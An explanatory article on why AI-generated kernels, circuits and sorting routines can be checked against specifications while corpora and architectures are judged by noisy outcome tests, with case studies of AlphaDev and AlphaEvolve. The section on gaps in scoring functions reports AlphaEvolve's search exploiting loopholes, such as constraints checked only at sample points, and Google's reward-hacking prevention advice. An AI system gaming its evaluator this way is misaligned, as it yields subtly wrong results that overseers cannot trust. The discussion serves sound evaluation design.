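# Why kernels and layouts are checkable while data and architectures are judged only by outcomes

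## Correctness specifications and outcome tests

A large language model is a program that continues a text one piece at a time. Building one takes many components, including chips, the software that runs on them, a network design, a training procedure and a very large body of text. Until recently, engineers made nearly all of these by hand, but AI systems now produce some of them. Google's AlphaEvolve uses language models to propose changes to code and keeps the changes that score best. It has contributed to the design of Google's AI chips, according to InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service*. A successor model is a model built with components that an earlier model produced or selected.

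Engineers can check some components against an exact specification. They accept others because a model trained with them scores well. How they would find a flaw in a component depends largely on which method they use.

### The components of a language model

Training runs mostly on GPUs (graphics processing units) and similar chips, which carry out thousands of arithmetic operations at once. Chip designers first fix what a circuit must compute and then choose its placement, or layout, which assigns the circuit's blocks to positions on the chip. A compiler translates programmers' code into instructions for the chip in steps called compiler passes, each of which rewrites the program into a form that should behave the same. A kernel is a small program that performs one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on a GPU or similar chip.

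A neural network runs on this machinery. Its architecture is the arrangement of its operations before any training. The architecture does not set the values of the parameters, the millions or billions of adjustable numbers that start out random. The optimizer is the rule that adjusts them after each batch of text to lower the loss, a measure of how badly the network predicts what comes next. The training text is called the corpus. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) documents the construction of SmolLM3, an openly released model with 3 billion parameters and a corpus of 11 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one).

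Developers usually train models in stages. The open model in *Olmo 3* (2025) went through a long first stage on general text, then shorter stages on specialised material and long documents, and then post-training, each with its own data and method. Post-training often uses preference data, which records which of several answers a person or a model judged better. A language model that scores or ranks answers this way is called a judge model. Developers use preference data to shape a model's traits, which are tendencies that show across many answers, such as a habit of flattering users.

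### What a specification claims

A specification is an exact statement of what a component must do on every allowed input. The philosopher Raymond Turner, in a phrase that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* takes up, describes it as having "correctness jurisdiction" over the thing built. If program and specification disagree, the program is at fault and the programmer has to change it. (Turner grants that people do sometimes revise the specification, for instance when it turns out to misstate what the client wanted.)

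For a kernel, the specification usually takes the form of a reference implementation, a slow, trusted program whose output defines the right answer for the faster one. Write k(x) for the kernel's output on input x and r(x) for the reference's. The claim is then

|k(x) − r(x)| ≤ τ, for every allowed x.

Here τ is the tolerance, the largest numerical difference at which two results count as equal. It usually has to be above zero because computers round, so two correct ways of adding the same numbers can differ in the last digits.

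A routine that sorts three numbers can be checked completely. Its specification has two parts: the output must be in ascending order, and it must contain the same three numbers as the input. Without the second part, a routine that always returned 0, 0, 0 would be correct. There are infinitely many inputs, but if the routine does nothing except compare and swap numbers, its behaviour depends only on their relative order. Three different numbers have six possible orders, and ties bring the total to thirteen arrangements, so testing one example of each shows whether the routine is correct for every input.

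Now suppose the programmer makes a mistake. The routine compares the first and second numbers, swaps them if needed, does the same with the second and third, and stops without rechecking the first pair. It sorts 1, 3, 2 correctly but turns 3, 2, 1 into 2, 3, 1 and then 2, 1, 3. Four of the six orders come out right, so a tester who picked an order at random five times would see no failure about 13% of the time, while one who tried all six would always find the fault.

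Kernels rarely allow such an exhaustive check. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench*, a set of 250 neural-network operations for which language models must write fast kernels, illustrates its format with the addition of two lists of 128 numbers. At 32 bits per number, even this operation has 2^8192 possible inputs. The benchmark runs each kernel on five random inputs of a fixed shape and passes it if every output matches the reference within an absolute and relative tolerance of 0.01. As Edsger Dijkstra pointed out in 1970, testing can reveal bugs but never establish that there are none. Still, whether a kernel meets the specification has a definite answer, even if no one has found it. A single input on which the outputs differ by more than the tolerance proves the kernel incorrect, however many other tests it has passed. An equivalence proof, a machine-checked argument that two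 programs agree on every allowed input, can show that the kernel is correct. The proof is only as reliable as its trusted base, which is everything it takes for granted, such as the specification, the proof checker and the model of the hardware.

### What an outcome test estimates

An outcome test judges a component by the loss or benchmark score of a model trained or run with it. For a corpus, the quantity of interest is the average score that models trained on it would reach, taken over all the random choices in a training run and all questions of the relevant kind. Nobody observes this average, because developers see only the scores of one or a few models on a finite list of questions.

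Suppose a developer trains one model on corpus A and another on corpus B, then tests both on the same 1,000 questions. The first gets 50.0% right and the second 50.5%, a lead of five questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the formulas for judging such a gap. When each answer is marked right or wrong, the standard error of one score (how far it typically falls from the model's true average because of which questions were chosen) is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1000), or about 1.6 percentage points. If the two models' errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(1.6² + 1.6²), or about 2.2 points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference then runs from roughly −3.9 to +4.9 points. Two equally good corpora would produce a gap of at least half a point, in either direction, about four times in five.

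Assuming independence overstates the standard error here, because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other. Miller therefore recommends comparing the models question by question. With a correlation of 0.5 between their scores, the standard error falls from 2.2 points to 1.6, still three times the gain in the example. In Miller's own example, a test needs 969 questions to detect a three-point difference 80% of the time. The required number is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so detecting a half-point difference would take about 35,000 questions.

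Benchmarks often have fewer questions than this. For its trial runs, Hugging Face cut most of its benchmarks to 1,000 questions to save time. It accepted the added noise, though looking at several benchmarks together reduced the effect. Related questions make results noisier. On one reading test that asks many questions about each passage, Miller found that the true standard error was three times the naive one. This noise also makes published rankings less reliable. *evalci* (2026) re-analysed a public comparison of many models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant.

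Test scores depend on the choice of questions, but training also adds noise, because a random seed fixes the network's starting parameters and the order in which it receives the texts. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained an existing model further to reason in Greek and spent weeks building new corpora to repair what looked like a weakness in the data. When they eventually repeated one run three times, changing only the seed, the scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. Every effect of data or method they had been interpreting was smaller than that 7.7-point range. They calculated that confirming their largest effect would have taken about 11 runs per variant, and a smaller one about 40, which was more than they could run.

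Three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, and a single bad run produced most of it. Models trained from scratch show smaller spreads, but these are still large enough to matter. Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, trained models on 25 corpora with three seeds each and found standard deviations between runs of up to 2 points at one billion parameters. With a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error of the difference in the example above rises from 2.2 points to 3.6. For architectures, Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, reports that changing the seed shifts scores by 2 to 4 points at a similar model size, and concludes that gains of around 2 points are often due to chance. Scores also depend on when training stops. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, found that scores on one science benchmark spanned a range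 of 1.7 points within the last 30 saved versions of one-billion-parameter models.

Outcome tests can still give firm answers when the effect is large enough and the runs are repeated. In *ReScraper* (2026), which compares ways of cleaning web pages for training, all five runs on one corpus scored higher than the best of five runs on another. Only the smallest model was tested repeatedly, because of the cost. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three runs of a 3-billion-parameter baseline averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 across a set of benchmarks, and a preliminary round of training on artificial sequences raised those averages by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. The baseline averages varied by half a point, so a gain of that size would have been much harder to distinguish from the variation between runs.

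### Why a corpus has no reference to match

More questions and more seeds would reduce the noise, but the result would still not be a specification, because a corpus produces no output that anyone could compare with a right answer. Its effect appears only after training and depends on everything else in the run.

The learning rate, which sets how far the optimizer moves the parameters at each step, can alone reverse a comparison between two datasets. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained the same small model on a well-known web corpus and on a version with stricter removal of duplicates. The original produced the better model at one learning rate, and the stricter version did at a slightly higher one. The amount of computation spent on training can also change the result. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and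 Hashimoto (2026) compared a sample of raw web text with five filtered versions of it, and the raw text went from the worst choice to the best as they increased the computation.

Which training corpus is better also depends on how much each of the model's skills matters to the developer. *Jais 2* (2026), a paper on Arabic-centred models, compared three web corpora. One was best for English and another for Arabic, and the developers chose the latter because Arabic was their priority. *Different Corpora, Different Skills?* (Vaira, Chavales and Nugues, 2026) compared the 1911 *Encyclopaedia Britannica* with a mixture that included dialogue and speech to children, using the same number of words and the same training procedure. The mixture won all 20 comparisons on a grammar test, but the encyclopaedia won 18 of 20 on a test of keeping track of objects as they move between boxes.

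A trusted corpus cannot serve as the reference that new corpora must stay close to, because a developer who replaces a corpus wants the new one to do better. The new corpus therefore has to differ, and only training shows which differences are harmless. Careful reasoning has a poor record of predicting this. Hugging Face notes, for example, that scientific papers can make small models worse, even though they look like ideal training material. Wang and colleagues also observe that developers have little theory to go on and must train models to find out.

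In practice, researchers train small models on each corpus and hope that the ranking carries over to larger ones. Magnusson and colleagues found that comparing models of 150 million parameters identified the better of two corpora for a one-billion-parameter model about 80% of the time. Wang and colleagues improved the agreement by training the small models at a very low learning rate, which raised the rank correlation with carefully tuned larger models above 0.95 across 23 corpora. This makes the outcome test better and probably useful, but it still predicts the result of a training run and doesn't establish any property of the text.

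### Correctness and quality in the same component

It would be a mistake to sort components into those with specifications and those with scores. Most have some of each.

A specification defines whether a kernel is correct, but engineers have to measure its speed. One KernelBench task multiplies a diagonal matrix, whose entries off the diagonal are all zero, by another matrix. The reference builds the whole diagonal matrix and multiplies it out. Several language models wrote kernels that instead scale each row of the other matrix, which gives the same answer more than 12 times as fast on one type of GPU. KernelBench calculates speedups only for kernels that have passed the correctness check. That order matters when the search for faster kernels is automated. InfoQ points out that an automated search exploits whatever its scoring program doesn't measure, so it can produce fast code that is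 subtly wrong in ways the tests miss.

Corpora have checkable properties too. One filter that Mohri and colleagues studied keeps a document only if it contains at least two occurrences of common English words from a fixed list, such as "the" and "with". We can check for every document whether a program applies this rule correctly, but that doesn't tell us whether the rule helps. In their experiments, the unfiltered text overtook the filtered text once the model was large enough and trained for long enough.

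The same holds for architectures. In most language models, the prediction at each position must depend only on earlier text. An engineer can test this by changing the last word of a passage and checking that no earlier prediction changes. Memory use can be calculated without training the model. To continue a text, a transformer (the design behind most current language models) stores intermediate results for every token so far, with a separate set for each of its attention heads, the units that look up relevant earlier text. Hugging Face calculates that these results take 4 gigabytes for an 8-billion-parameter model with 32 heads per layer and a text of 8,192 tokens. Letting each group of four heads share one set cuts this to 1 gigabyte. But to find out how much sharing lowers the quality of the answers, developers train the model both ways and compare the scores.

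## AlphaDev's sorting and hashing routines

AlphaDev is a Google DeepMind system that writes very short programs in assembly language, the basic instructions a processor carries out. Its best-known programs sort three, four or five numbers. Software runs such routines constantly, because sorting a long list usually means splitting it into small pieces and calling a short routine on each. These routines are small enough that a finite test can establish whether they are correct.

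### Assembly programming as a game

In *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023) turned writing a routine into a single-player game. The player starts with an empty program and adds one instruction per move. Routines for a fixed number of items use three kinds of instruction. A copy transfers a value between memory and a register (one of the processor's few built-in storage slots) or between two registers. A comparison records which of two values is larger. A conditional copy takes effect only if the latest comparison had a particular result.

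The state of the game consists of the program so far and the contents of memory and registers after that program runs on a fixed set of test inputs. The reward depends on correctness and speed. The system scores correctness by comparing the program's outputs with the correctly sorted lists, and speed by either deducting a penalty for each instruction or measuring the running time. Counting instructions works well for programs without branches (jumps to another part of the code), where Mankowitz and colleagues found correlations of at least 0.98 between program length and running time. For branching routines that handle up to five numbers, the correlation was −0.68, so they rewarded measured speed instead.

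AlphaDev chooses its moves much like AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go. A neural network proposes moves and predicts how good the finished program will be, and a search explores the moves that could follow. Starting from scratch, AlphaDev found a 17-instruction program for sorting three numbers and a 42-instruction program for sorting five, while the best human versions had 18 and 46 instructions. For four numbers, it matched the best human version at 28 instructions.

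### Speed and adoption

DeepMind's engineers translated the routines into C++ and submitted them to libc++, the C++ standard library of the open-source compiler project LLVM. LLVM merged the change, *Introduce branchless sorting functions for sort3, sort4 and sort5*, in April 2022, more than a year before the paper appeared. Mankowitz and colleagues report improvements of up to 70% for sequences of five numbers and roughly 1.7% for sequences of more than 250,000.

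The second figure varies across the three processors and three number types in the paper's supplement. For 262,144 elements, the results range from 2.8% faster to 1.2% slower. The slowdown occurred with floating-point numbers on an Intel processor.

Most of the gain on short sequences probably came from removing branches. Processors predict which way a branch will go and lose time when they are wrong. In *Applying Sorting Networks to Synthesize Optimized Sorting Libraries*, Codish, Cruz-Filipe and colleagues (2015) had already sped up a standard sorting method by using branch-free routines for short lists. They built these routines from sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of steps that each compare two values and swap them if necessary. Mankowitz and colleagues credit both the removal of branches and a new instruction sequence. But sorting four numbers became 57% to 75% faster even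 though AlphaDev saved no instructions there.

The translation into C++ also means that users run whatever instructions their compiler generates, and AlphaDev never tested those. Tools exist for checking them, such as the software included with the sorting library djbsort (2026), which analyses compiled sorting code and verifies it for all possible inputs.

### Why a finite test covers every input

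For three numbers, AlphaDev's correctness test runs a candidate on all thirteen arrangements, ties included. To count the arrangements of n numbers, suppose that k of the values are different. Divide the n positions into k groups of equal values, and then put the groups in order:

number of arrangements = Σ S(n, k) · k!, for k from 1 to n,

where S(n, k) is the number of ways to divide n things into k groups. For n = 3 this gives 1 + 3·2 + 1·6 = 13. Four numbers have 75 arrangements and five have 541.

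Testing one example of each possible ordering, including ties, is enough because the permitted instructions only copy and compare values. Replacing each number in the input 40, 7, 7 with its rank gives 2, 1, 1. Every comparison has the same result for both inputs, so the program makes the same copies and each item ends up in the same position. If the program sorts 2, 1, 1, it must also sort 40, 7, 7.

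The argument fails if a program can use the numbers in any other way. A routine that skipped a step when its first input was 1,000,003 could pass all thirteen tests and still be wrong. A routine that read a register before writing to it would depend on whatever an earlier program had left there, but AlphaDev's rules forbid this.

A routine can sort every arrangement of different numbers and still fail when two are equal, so tests need to include ties. Suppose a program puts the larger of a and b in a spare register with two conditional copies, one for a < b and one for a > b, then puts the smaller number first and copies the spare register into second place. This sorts any two different numbers, but if a and b are equal, neither conditional copy happens and the old contents of the spare register end up in the output. In *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels*, Ullrich and Hack (2024) used a more conventional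 search to look for the same kind of routine as AlphaDev, and tested only arrangements of different numbers. They argued that this was enough because their routines contain no constants, but the program above contains none either. The three-number routine they print does handle ties correctly, but their test couldn't have caught one that didn't.

The number of arrangements grows quickly, to 4,683 for six numbers and 545,835 for eight. Sorting networks need fewer tests because a network that sorts every sequence of zeros and ones sorts every sequence of numbers. This is the zero-one principle, and it reduces the tests for eight inputs to 2^8 = 256. The principle can fail for assembly programs, because comparing and copying are separate instructions and a program can copy values other than the ones it has just compared. Mankowitz and colleagues give a 26-instruction program that sorts all sixteen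 sequences of four zeros and ones but fails on 4, 3, 2, 1. They proved that the principle holds again if every conditional copy involves only values within the range of the two last compared. Restricting the search in this way allowed them to extend it to eight numbers.

### The swap move and its precondition

The instruction that AlphaDev saved on three numbers shows how a piece of code can be correct in one program and wrong in another. Call the inputs A, B and C. The standard network first sorts B and C, so that B ≤ C from then on. Two more steps place A, and together they compute:

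- smallest: min(A, B, C)
- middle: max(min(A, C), B)
- largest: max(A, C)

AlphaDev's version computes the smallest of A, B and C as min(A, B), which is correct because B ≤ C. Before the last comparison, the older code uses an instruction to replace A with min(A, C) in the register that will hold the smallest number. AlphaDev omits that instruction. Mankowitz and colleagues call this the "swap move". They also describe a "copy move" for sorting eight numbers, which shortens max(B, min(A, C, D)) to max(B, min(A, C)) where earlier steps guarantee that D ≥ min(A, C).

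If the first step is left out and the last two steps receive the input 3, 2, 1, the older code still produces 1, 2, 3. The shortened formulas give min(3, 2) = 2, max(min(3, 1), 2) = 2 and max(3, 1) = 3, so the output is 2, 2, 3, which loses the 1. On its own, the shortened fragment sorts only the eight arrangements in which B ≤ C and fails on the other five.

The specification of this fragment has to include a precondition, which is a condition that must hold before the code runs, and whether it holds depends on the surrounding program. Justine (2023), in *Understanding DeepMind's Sorting Algorithm*, ran a version of the fragment by itself, got a wrongly sorted list and took it for a mistake. Justine then learned from a comment in libc++ that the function works "under the assumption that *__y and *__z are already ordered". The library's routine for five numbers uses the function three times,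 always after earlier steps have ordered the relevant pair. A programmer who rearranged those steps could break the routine without changing the function. Testing the whole routine on all 541 arrangements would reveal the error, because the test would include the steps that establish the precondition.

Even a complete routine that sorts correctly can damage the surrounding code. The paper's supplement prints the 28-instruction program for four numbers inside a C++ wrapper, which must declare the registers that the program overwrites but omits one of them, r10d. If the compiler had stored another value there, the program would destroy it while still sorting the four numbers correctly, and a test that checked only the sorted output would miss the damage. The libc++ version avoids this problem because it is ordinary C++, so the compiler assigns the registers itself.

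### Shorter and faster routines from other methods

Mankowitz and colleagues also wrote that no program shorter than 17 instructions can sort three numbers, based on a search through roughly 10^32 programs that took more than three days. Within two months, *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (Neri, 2023) presented two shorter programs, with 14 and 15 instructions. The 14-instruction program contains a loop. The other has no branches but looks up each number's destination in a small table, using kinds of instruction that AlphaDev didn't have.

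Ullrich and Hack largely settled the matter by confirming the original claim for programs that use only copies, comparisons and conditional copies. They count 11 instructions, compared with AlphaDev's 17, because they leave out the six that load the numbers from memory and store them again. They also proved a new result, that sorting four numbers takes at least 20 instructions by the same count. This proof holds even though they ignored ties, because a routine that was correct on every input would also pass their easier test, and no 19-instruction program passed it.

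Both proofs of minimal length depend on a search program having missed nothing. *An Answer to the Bose-Nelson Sorting Problem for 11 and 12 Channels* (2020) relied less on trusting its search program. It showed that a sorting network for 11 inputs needs at least 35 compare-and-swap steps. The search produced a certificate, which was verified by a separate program that had a machine-checked proof of its own correctness.

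The conventional search was also much faster, even on a notebook computer. Ullrich and Hack's fastest setting found a routine for sorting three numbers in 97 milliseconds and one for five in 11 minutes. They put AlphaDev's times, on Google's specialised AI chips, at 6 minutes and about 17 hours. They then listed and timed all 5,602 shortest routines for three numbers. Although these had the same length, their times on the benchmark ranged from 5.8 to 10.9 milliseconds. AlphaDev's routine took 6.7 milliseconds, and a compiler-optimised plain C++ version took 6.6. Neri's plain C++ version was also faster than AlphaDev's routine, which took 6% to 29% longer depending on the compiler and processor.

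Even a fast routine may not speed up the program around it. In *Improving Merge Sort and Quick Sort Performance by Utilizing Alphadev's Sorting Networks*, Aly, Jensen and ElAarag (2025) made quicksort, a common sorting method, about 1.5 times as fast on lists that were already in order. But Justine's own sorting function became about 8% faster when she removed the short routines. These comparisons cast doubt on how much AlphaDev improved on existing methods, but none of them revealed an input that its deployed routines sort wrongly. LLVM simplified the library's sorting code in 2024 and kept the branch-free routines.

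### Decoding and hashing

AlphaDev's other results had weaker checks. One is a decoder for VarInt, a format that stores small whole numbers in fewer bytes than large ones. It runs about three times as fast as the human version. Its specification is as exact as the one for sorting, because each encoded input has exactly one right answer. But the decoder does arithmetic on its input, so the argument from ranks doesn't apply. Mankowitz and colleagues tested it on 80 examples chosen to cover common uses, so it could still be wrong on other inputs.

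Hashing differs from both because correct output is only part of what makes a hash function good. A hash function turns a key, such as a user name, into a number that determines where in a table a program stores the matching record. Mankowitz and Michi (2023), in *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms*, report that AlphaDev made one widely used hash function 30% faster for keys of 9 to 16 bytes, and that Google released the new version in Abseil, its open-source C++ library.

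Within a run of the program, a hash function must always give the same number for the same key, or the program will look for a record in the wrong place. Engineers can check this by reading the code to confirm that the result depends only on the key and on settings that stay fixed. Different keys should also rarely collide, meaning that they give the same number. Some collisions are unavoidable, because there are 2^128 possible 16-byte keys, an average of 2^64 for each value of a 64-bit hash. A single collision therefore doesn't prove that a hash function is incorrect, whereas one wrongly sorted list is enough to prove that a sorting routine is. The hash function's quality depends on how often the keys that people actually use collide. A function that ignored the last byte of every key would do well on keys that differ elsewhere but very badly on a list of names ending in 1, 2, 3 and so on.

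The developers therefore relied on measurements. A commenter on Hacker News who said they had reviewed the work wrote that the function "almost passed smhasher", a standard set of tests for hash functions. It also spread keys from real workloads well, so the team tried it in production and kept it. If another set of keys collided often, programs would usually slow down but still give correct results, because a hash table normally compares the full key before it returns a record. An attacker who knew such a set could use it to slow a service down.

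Other commenters objected that a search guided by tests yields a function that passes those tests but still has bad sets of keys that someone could find. They would have preferred a universal hash function, which takes a random seed and provably makes any two different keys collide for only a small fraction of seeds. One classic example computes ((a·x + b) mod p) mod m for a key x, where p is a prime number larger than any key, m is the number of places in the table, and the seed supplies a and b. Any two different keys then share a place with probability at most about 1/m. One commenter replied that a function with slightly more collisions can still make a table faster if it takes less time to compute, and that only a benchmark can show whether it does.

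## AlphaEvolve's changes to Google's training infrastructure

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses general-purpose language models to edit up to hundreds of lines of ordinary code, whereas AlphaDev built short assembly programs one instruction at a time. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) describes four uses of the system on Google's own computing infrastructure. It changed two rules, one for dividing up matrix multiplications and one for assigning jobs to machines, as well as the code for an operation called attention and an arithmetic circuit for a TPU (Tensor Processing Unit, Google's own AI chip). Google's engineers checked the attention code and the circuit against the versions they replaced. The two rules only choose among options that should all work, so the engineers measured how much time or capacity the rules saved.

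### The search loop

A user supplies a starting program, with comments marking the blocks that AlphaEvolve may change, and a scoring function that runs a program and returns one or more numbers, where higher is better. AlphaEvolve then repeats these steps:

1. It draws a program from a database of earlier attempts, along with a few others as inspiration.
2. It puts these programs, their scores and the user's instructions into a prompt.
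3. A language model answers with an edit, consisting of a passage of the current code and the text to replace it.
4. AlphaEvolve applies the edit and runs the scoring function on the new program.
5. If the new program is promising, it stays in the database and can be the starting point for a later edit.

In the white paper's example, the starting program trains an image classifier. The language model generates edits that expand the network from three blocks to six and change the optimizer, and the scoring function measures the resulting classifier's accuracy. The loop works the same way whether the scoring function compares a kernel with a reference implementation or trains a whole network.

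In the 2025 version of AlphaEvolve, the fast Gemini 2.0 Flash supplied many edits and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro supplied occasional better ones. Because a search needs thousands of edits and scoring a single program can take around 100 hours of computing time, AlphaEvolve tries new programs on small tests first. Its database also keeps programs that differ from the current best, so that the search doesn't settle on one approach too early. When Novikov and colleagues gave the language model the same starting program every time, rather than programs from the database, the results on two mathematical tasks were worse.

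### Gaps in the scoring function

In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems and found that the search sometimes exploited loopholes in the set-up, which they call a "cheating phenomenon". One cause was a scoring function that checked a condition only at separate points when it had to hold everywhere. For example, if a problem requires a curve that never goes below zero, but the scoring function checks it only at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, a curve that dips below zero between those points will pass. If such dips raise the score, the search will tend to find them.

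Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a guide for AlphaEvolve's users, advises them to confirm that the code outside the marked blocks hasn't changed, hide the scoring code from the language model, and suspect memorised answers when a program finishes in microseconds. The guide also recommends fixed random seeds, so that the same program gets the same score each time. But a search can adapt to one fixed set of inputs, so users should also test the winning program on data that wasn't used in the search.

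Google's advice is less consistent on whether a nearly correct program should get credit. Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target* tells users to make correctness a "hard gate", so that a wrong program fails however fast it is. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* recommends a score of 0.8 for a program that passes four tests out of five, because the search can build on it. Suppose a user scores each program by adding the fraction of tests it passes to its speed relative to the original. The original scores 1 + 1 = 2. A program that fails one test in five but runs 1.5 times as fast scores 0.8 + 1.5 = 2.3, so the wrong program ranks higher. Partial credit is safer if the winning program must pass a strict check before anyone uses it. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes a stricter setup, in which only correct programs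 return to the database.

Writing a good scoring function can take much longer than running the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of AlphaEvolve's users, describes experts who spent many months finding out which constraints and rewards led to valid solutions. Georgiev and colleagues, however, usually set up a problem within a few hours.

### The tiling rule

Training Gemini involves multiplying large matrices. The kernel that does this cuts them into blocks, or tiles, to balance the time spent on arithmetic against the time spent moving data. The best tile size depends on the shapes of the matrices, the chip's memory and the surrounding operations. Engineers used to search for a good size for each new shape or hand-write a rule for choosing it. AlphaEvolve's task was to improve the rule.

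A small example shows why the tile size doesn't affect the mathematical result. Writing a semicolon where a new row starts, let

A = [1 2 3 4 ; 5 6 7 8] and B = [1 0 ; 0 1 ; 1 1 ; 2 0].

The top-left entry of the product AB is 1·1 + 2·0 + 3·1 + 4·2 = 12, and the whole product is [12 5 ; 28 13]. Now cut A after its second column and B after its second row, and multiply the matching tiles:

- [1 2 ; 5 6] × [1 0 ; 0 1] = [1 2 ; 5 6]
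- [3 4 ; 7 8] × [1 1 ; 2 0] = [11 3 ; 23 7]

Adding the two results gives [12 5 ; 28 13] again. The top-left entry is now (1·1 + 2·0) + (3·1 + 4·2), which is the same sum with brackets added.

Brackets don't change a sum in exact arithmetic, but they can change it when a computer rounds. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. Going from left to right, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 after each addition and ends with 100. If the sum is split into two tiles of two numbers each, the computer gets 100 from the first and 0.8 from the second, then rounds the total of 100.8 to 101. The exact answer is 101.2. Tiles that only divide the rows of A or the columns of B don't have this effect, because they leave each sum whole.

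AlphaEvolve could change the rule that picks the tile size, but not the code that multiplies the tiles. Novikov and colleagues conclude that the kernel stays correct by construction, and they report no separate comparison of its outputs. Their conclusion depends on the kernel already handling every tile size correctly. For example, if a matrix has five columns and the tiles are two columns wide, the last tile is half empty, and the kernel has to allow for that. A mistake in the code for partly empty tiles could stay hidden until a new rule picked a size that produced them.

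To test speed, the AlphaEvolve team collected matrix shapes from the kernel's users, timed candidate rules on real TPUs with half of the shapes, and kept the other half for testing the finished rule. With that rule, the kernel ran 23% faster on average than with the experts' rule, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%, and Google put the new rule into production. The search took days. The white paper compares this with several months of engineering work, while Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), compares it with weeks.

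### The FlashAttention code

FlashAttention is a common fast way to compute attention, a transformer's look-up of earlier text. AlphaEvolve edited the computation itself, in an intermediate form of the code that a compiler had already produced and optimized. Engineers normally read this form only when debugging. The code was for running a finished model on GPUs, so the changes speed up using a model rather than training it.

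An edit at this level can easily introduce a bug, such as reading a value before another step has stored it. Novikov and colleagues therefore used the original as the reference implementation and compared every modified version with it on random inputs. They don't give the number of test inputs or the tolerance. They report that human experts then confirmed the final version to be correct for all possible inputs, but they don't explain how. The experts may have read the code carefully or used a machine-checked proof, which would be far better evidence.

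The attention kernel became 32% faster, and the code that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs became 15% faster. Google adopted the other three results, but the white paper presents these speedups only as a sign of what AlphaEvolve could contribute to compilers.

### The TPU circuit

Engineers describe a circuit in a hardware language such as Verilog, and software called a synthesis tool turns the description into logic gates. AlphaEvolve started with the Verilog for an arithmetic circuit in the TPU's matrix multiplication unit and searched for ways to reduce the circuit's area and power consumption without changing its function. It found some bits that the circuit didn't need.

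For example, adding two four-bit numbers gives at most 15 + 15 = 30, which fits in five bits. If a circuit has a sixth bit for the result, that bit is always zero, and removing it saves space without changing any answer. An engineer could confirm this by trying all 256 pairs of inputs. Two 16-bit inputs have more than four billion possible pairs, so engineers often use software that proves two circuits equivalent instead.

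Novikov and colleagues write that AlphaEvolve's change to the TPU design had to pass "robust verification methods", which they don't name, and that TPU designers validated it. Google then included the change in an upcoming TPU. The synthesis tools independently found the same simplification, but AlphaEvolve found it earlier in the design process. The finished chip would therefore probably have been much the same without AlphaEvolve.

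### The scheduling rule

Borg, the software that manages Google's data centres, assigns each incoming job to a machine. If a machine runs out of memory while some of its processor cores are idle, it can't take any more jobs and those cores go to waste. An early version of AlphaEvolve wrote a rule that scores the available machines, and Borg gives preference to those with the highest score. Write c for the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and m for the share of its free memory. The score is

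−(c + m + m/c + c/m).

The last two terms sum to 2 when c equals m and to more when c and m differ, so the rule favours machines on which the job would use similar fractions of the free cores and free memory. Suppose a job needs 2 cores and 8 gigabytes of memory. A machine with 4 cores and 16 gigabytes free has c = m = 0.5 and scores −3. One with 4 cores and 80 gigabytes free has c = 0.5 and m = 0.1, and scores −5.8. Two such jobs would fill the first machine exactly, but on the second they would use all the free cores and leave 64 gigabytes of memory stranded.

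Unlike the circuit, the scheduling rule can't give a wrong output, because Borg has already excluded the machines that can't run the job. Its quality depends on how much capacity it wastes over many jobs. Novikov and colleagues used a simulator to score candidate rules on past workloads, then tested the chosen rule on recent workloads that the search hadn't used. After Google introduced the rule in all its data centres, measurements showed that it recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources.

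That figure is hard to establish. A simulator can run the same jobs under the old and new rules, but once the new rule runs everywhere, nobody can observe what the old one would have done. Novikov and colleagues give no margin of error. Still, the measurements agreed with the simulator, and the rule had been in production for more than a year by May 2025, so a real gain seems likely. The gain may not last, because the rule suits Google's particular mix of jobs. If that mix changed, the rule could become worse than its predecessor without causing an error that would alert engineers. The simplified circuit does not carry this risk, because it gives the same output as the original on every input, whatever the workload.

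### Deployments in 2026

Google Cloud offered AlphaEvolve to selected customers from December 2025, and *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) announced its general release in July 2026. Google was already using it regularly to design TPUs by May, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026). It took two days instead of months to find better rules for deciding which data to keep in fast memory. In Spanner, Google's database system, it cut the amount of data written to storage per unit users asked to save by 20%. Its compiler suggestions reduced the storage space software takes up by nearly 9%.

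In the same announcement, Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean describes a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into its next TPUs. This doesn't sound much like the removal of a few unnecessary bits, so he may mean a different circuit. The announcement gives no figures for the circuit's area or power consumption and doesn't explain how anyone checked it.

Some customers use AlphaEvolve on components that have no reference to match. The payments company Klarna tried nearly 6,000 candidate programs in three weeks and reports doubling the training speed of one of its largest models while improving the model's quality. InfoQ notes that all such figures come from Google or its customers and that there are no independent benchmarks. In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, Davis (2025) called the original infrastructure results impressive but wrote that Google had published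 too little for him to evaluate them in depth.

### Whether Gemini improved itself

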